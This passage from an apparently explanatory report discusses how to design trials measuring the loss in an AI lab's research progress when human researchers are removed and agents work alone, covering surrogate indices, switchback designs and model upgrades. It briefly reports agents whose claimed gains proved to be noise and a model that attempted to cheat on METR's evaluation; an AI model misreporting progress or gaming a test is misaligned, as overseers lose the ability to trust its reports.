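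Stopping a trial once the loss levels off can lead to a serious underestimate of the long-run loss. In the earlier example with early disruption and a long-run loss of 60%, the loss first falls, stays at about 24% from the end of the third week to the end of the fifth, and then rises. A company that stopped during those two weeks would report that it had narrowly passed Cotra's 25% test.

### Ways to get an answer sooner

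Experimenters can speed up the depletion of the human backlog by starting the unstaffed arm without it. They hide the list of ideas, the plans and the written advice from that arm's agents, but leave them in place for the staffed baseline. If both arms lost them, the people in the baseline would spend the first weeks rebuilding the list, and the measured loss from removing people would be too small. This method is accurate only if taking the backlog away has the same effect as using it up. It may overstate the loss, because agents that had worked alone for months might have built a list of their own.

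Hiding the ideas also speeds up only some of the losses. In the earlier example, where missing ideas caused 20 points of a 60% loss, it raises the loss measured in a 12-week trial from 20% to 32%. Nearly all of the remaining 28 points come from the tests and the code, which the experimenters can't take away without stopping the research.

Restoring an older version of the code would remove tools that humans had built, but it would also give the agents easier problems. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible, shows this effect. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR had six AI models continue from a late record, and the two best achieved real speed-ups of only about 1% and 1.5%. From an early record they would probably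 have done far better, partly by repeating what people had already published.

Experimenters could also run the trial normally but leave the early weeks out of the analysis. If they discard the first 12 weeks, the average of the remaining weeks reaches 80% of the long-run loss at about week 28 instead of week 60. This also removes most of the early disruption from the result. The approach assumes that the experimenters know roughly how long the stock lasts, and they have to fix the cut-off in advance.

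Experimenters could also measure the time until work stalls, which would directly test Cotra's guess that progress would stop within weeks. The median is known once half the projects have stalled, even if the others are still going. Those others count as "longer than the trial", and dropping them would make the agents look worse than they are. A project that goes two weeks without progress has not necessarily stalled. According to The Decoder, leading speedrun contributors told METR in interviews that most of their time went into ideas that failed. The experimenters should therefore call a project stalled only after a gap longer than almost any in the staffed baseline.

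Experimenters need to verify the progress that agents report. Two older models in METR's test, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to improve on the record, but careful checks showed that their gains were noise. Agents like these could report improvements every week of a trial without making any.

METR measured progress against money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300, although each run could spend up to $10,000. Experimenters could similarly let the unstaffed arm spend its budget faster so that it stalls sooner. This assumes that the stock runs down with work rather than with time. That is reasonable for a list of ideas, but other laboratories' publications may make a research direction outdated, however fast the agents work.

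### Predicting the late result from the early one

The economist Susan Athey and co-authors proposed a way to estimate long-term effects without waiting for them. Their surrogate index is a prediction of the long-term outcome from several short-term measures. For a removal ablation, the experimenters would collect records of past projects and fit a formula that predicts a project's progress over a year, Y, from its state after 12 weeks, S, and its starting characteristics, X:

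$$\mu(S, X) = E[Y \mid S, X]$$

S might include the score on a hidden test and the numbers of untested ideas and known bugs. The experimenters would then run the trial for 12 weeks, apply the formula to every project and compare the average predictions for the two arms.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a business experiment in which this worked well. After the first month, the index's estimates of the treatment's effect were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue. By contrast, choosing a policy by its effect on revenue over one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

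*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the method's assumptions. No unmeasured factor may influence both the treatment assignment and the outcome, a condition that randomisation satisfies. The treatment may affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. The relation between the short-term measures and the long-term outcome must be the same in the old records as in the trial.

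A removal ablation breaks the last two assumptions, because the past projects had human researchers. Suppose a project had only 30 untested ideas left in week 12. In the old records, this shortage hardly mattered because researchers had thought of more ideas by week 16, so the formula predicts a good year. In the unstaffed arm, nobody replaces the ideas when they run out. In effect, the index predicts the results if the researchers came back after 12 weeks, but the company wants to know what would happen if they stayed away.

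The prediction can even have the wrong sign. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases customers' short-term engagement but reduces the number who stay. Similarly, agents that never tidy their code could make more progress in week 12 but less over the year.

A simpler approach is to multiply the short-term effect by a conversion factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, calls this an "autosurrogate". In the gradual model, the right factor for a 12-week trial is 1.5 if the time constant is 4 weeks, 2.7 if 12 weeks and 4.5 if 23 weeks. Choosing between these factors, or fitting a proper index, first requires at least one long trial without people. Later trials could then be much shorter.

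### Why alternating periods hides the loss

A company with only one laboratory could send its researchers away for a month, bring them back for a month, and repeat this several times. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing new fares. If only some drivers get the new fares, their behaviour affects the other drivers, so the company switches the whole city between old and new fares at random times.

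The design must account for carryover, the effect of earlier periods on later ones. Bojinov and colleagues assume that an outcome depends only on the current period and a fixed number m of earlier ones. They aim to estimate the effect of permanently adopting the change, which is also the aim of a removal ablation. But a period provides evidence about permanent adoption only if the m periods before it had the same treatment. A ride-hailing company can easily meet this condition, because the effect of surge pricing typically fades within one or two hours and the experiment can run for weeks.

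If a laboratory's inherited stock decayed with a 12-week time constant, 5% of it would remain after 36 weeks. A two-week ride-hailing experiment lasts at least 168 times as long as its carryover. A laboratory experiment with a 36-week carryover would have to run for more than a century to match that ratio.

Switching faster makes the measured loss almost disappear. Suppose people contribute only to the stock, which refills at the same rate as it runs down, and the company alternates four weeks with people and four weeks without. After a few rounds, the stock stays between 42% and 58% of its full level. The laboratory makes about 70% of its normal progress in both kinds of period, so the measured removal loss is under 1%, although the long-run loss is 60%. The difference between periods is small because people's earlier work still helps after they leave, and the stock takes time to recover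 when they return.

*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) analyses carryover that fades exponentially, as it does in this example. The error of a standard switchback shrinks no faster than the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error requires an experiment at least eight times as long. Discarding a burn-in period after every switch improves the rate to roughly the square root, so the experiment need only be about four times as long. If the laboratory used 36-week periods and discarded the first 24 weeks of each, it would measure a loss of 53%, which is close to the true loss. However, one staffed and one unstaffed period would take 72 weeks.

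Bojinov and colleagues also assume that outcomes don't depend on future assignments. This assumption holds for passengers who don't know the next hour's fares, but researchers who know they will be away starting Monday can spend Friday writing instructions. Choosing the dates at random and announcing them at the last minute would help. Even then, switchbacks are suitable only for studying contributions whose absence becomes noticeable within hours or days, such as restarting crashed runs.

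### When the researchers return

The trial continues after people come back, because they have to find out what the agents did. They will read code and results, repair some of the work and discard some of it. In the staffed baseline, people did this as they went along, and it slowed them down. In the unstaffed arm, people do this work after they return, so the time it takes counts toward the removal loss.

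Suppose the baseline makes 100 units of progress in 12 weeks and the unstaffed arm makes 80, an apparent loss of 20%. The returning researchers then need three weeks to understand the work, make no new progress in that time, and discard a quarter of the results. After 15 weeks, the unstaffed arm has 60 units and the baseline has 125, a loss of 52%. A company that never intended to bring its researchers back would avoid the three weeks of reading, but would still have 60 useful units after 12 weeks instead of 100, a loss of 40%. The experimenters should publish both figures.

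Discarding a quarter is plausible, since the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. The reading may take longer than three weeks. At OpenAI's reported rate of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher each day, each researcher's agents would do 342 workdays of work in 12 weeks. If a person could review 20 hours of agent work in an hour (another guess), reviewing all of it would take about 17 working days.

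One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If people lose track while supervising agents, they will probably understand even less after three months away. But by mid-2026, many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was about as good as human code, including how easily another engineer could build on it. They were judging code from a staffed company, though, and agents that nobody reviews might write worse code.

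After the researchers return, the trial should continue until the two arms make equal weekly progress. During this time, the researchers can log how they spend their hours to show what the agents ran short of in their absence. If they mostly write new tests, the old ones had stopped being useful, and if they mostly propose ideas, the agents had run out of good ones.

### Models that change during the trial

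A long trial measures the loss better, but the company may no longer use the tested models by the time the trial ends. METR tracks the length of task, in human working time, that AI agents can complete at a given success rate. When it updated its estimates on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At a doubling time of 3.6 to 4 months, the newest models would handle tasks a little over twice as long after a 19-week trial, and eight to ten times as long after a year.

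These figures are uncertain. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark greatly exaggerates how much AI can do in real work and how fast that is growing. He calculates from company data that the tasks on which agents succeed 80% of the time are only about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. But OpenAI's own records show that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Some of this rise may reflect a change in the tasks that researchers delegated, as the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) points out.

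A company would also probably switch to a new model before even a 12-week trial ended. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

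If both arms keep the original model, the result is easy to interpret but describes an outdated system. The loss from removing researchers could be larger with newer models, because better models also help people. Suppose the old model makes 40 units of progress alone and 100 with researchers, while its successor makes 70 alone and 200 with researchers. The loss rises from 60% to 65%, even though the newer model makes more progress alone. Self-ratings by Anthropic's staff give some reason to take this possibility seriously. The Indian Express reports that those using the company's best internal model in autumn 2026 rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier.

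If both arms switch to each new model on the same day, the trial stays up to date, but the new models bring outside human work into the unstaffed arm. OpenAI's researchers told the company that the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. A new model may also have learned from recent research, which would give the agents new ideas just as their old ones ran out. If the company trained the model on its own code and notes, the model might also contain work from the staffed baseline. The trial could then miss most of the loss from removing everyone.

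Repeated, overlapping trials would reduce both problems. The company could start a 26-week trial every 13 weeks, with both arms using the newest model at the start and keeping it until that trial ends.

| Approach | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model in both arms | How the loss grows over time for one system | The system is out of date by the end |
| Upgrade both arms together | The loss for a team that keeps receiving better models | Each upgrade brings in human work |
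| Overlapping trials, each with its own model | How the loss grows over time and how it changes between models | Cost, and fewer projects in each trial |

The company can compare early and late weeks within a trial to see how the loss grows, and the same weeks across trials to see what a new model changes. Suppose the first trial shows a loss of 25% in weeks 1–13 and 45% in weeks 14–26, and the second shows 15% in its first 13 weeks. If the loss grows in the same proportion, the company can predict a loss of about 27% in the second trial's last 13 weeks, three months before the trial ends. This is a crude surrogate index, but it comes from projects that really had no researchers. It would still fail if the new model used up its backlog much faster than the old one.

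Two trials would be running at any time, each with 37 unstaffed projects. At the $2 million per project per month assumed earlier, they would use $444 million of research spending a quarter, or about 15% of the invented company's budget. A cheaper plan would be to run one full-size trial for a year on a single model, then withdraw one or two teams for 12 weeks whenever a new model arrived. Those small trials would be too noisy to test the 25% cut-off, but they could show whether the agents got stuck much sooner or much later than before.
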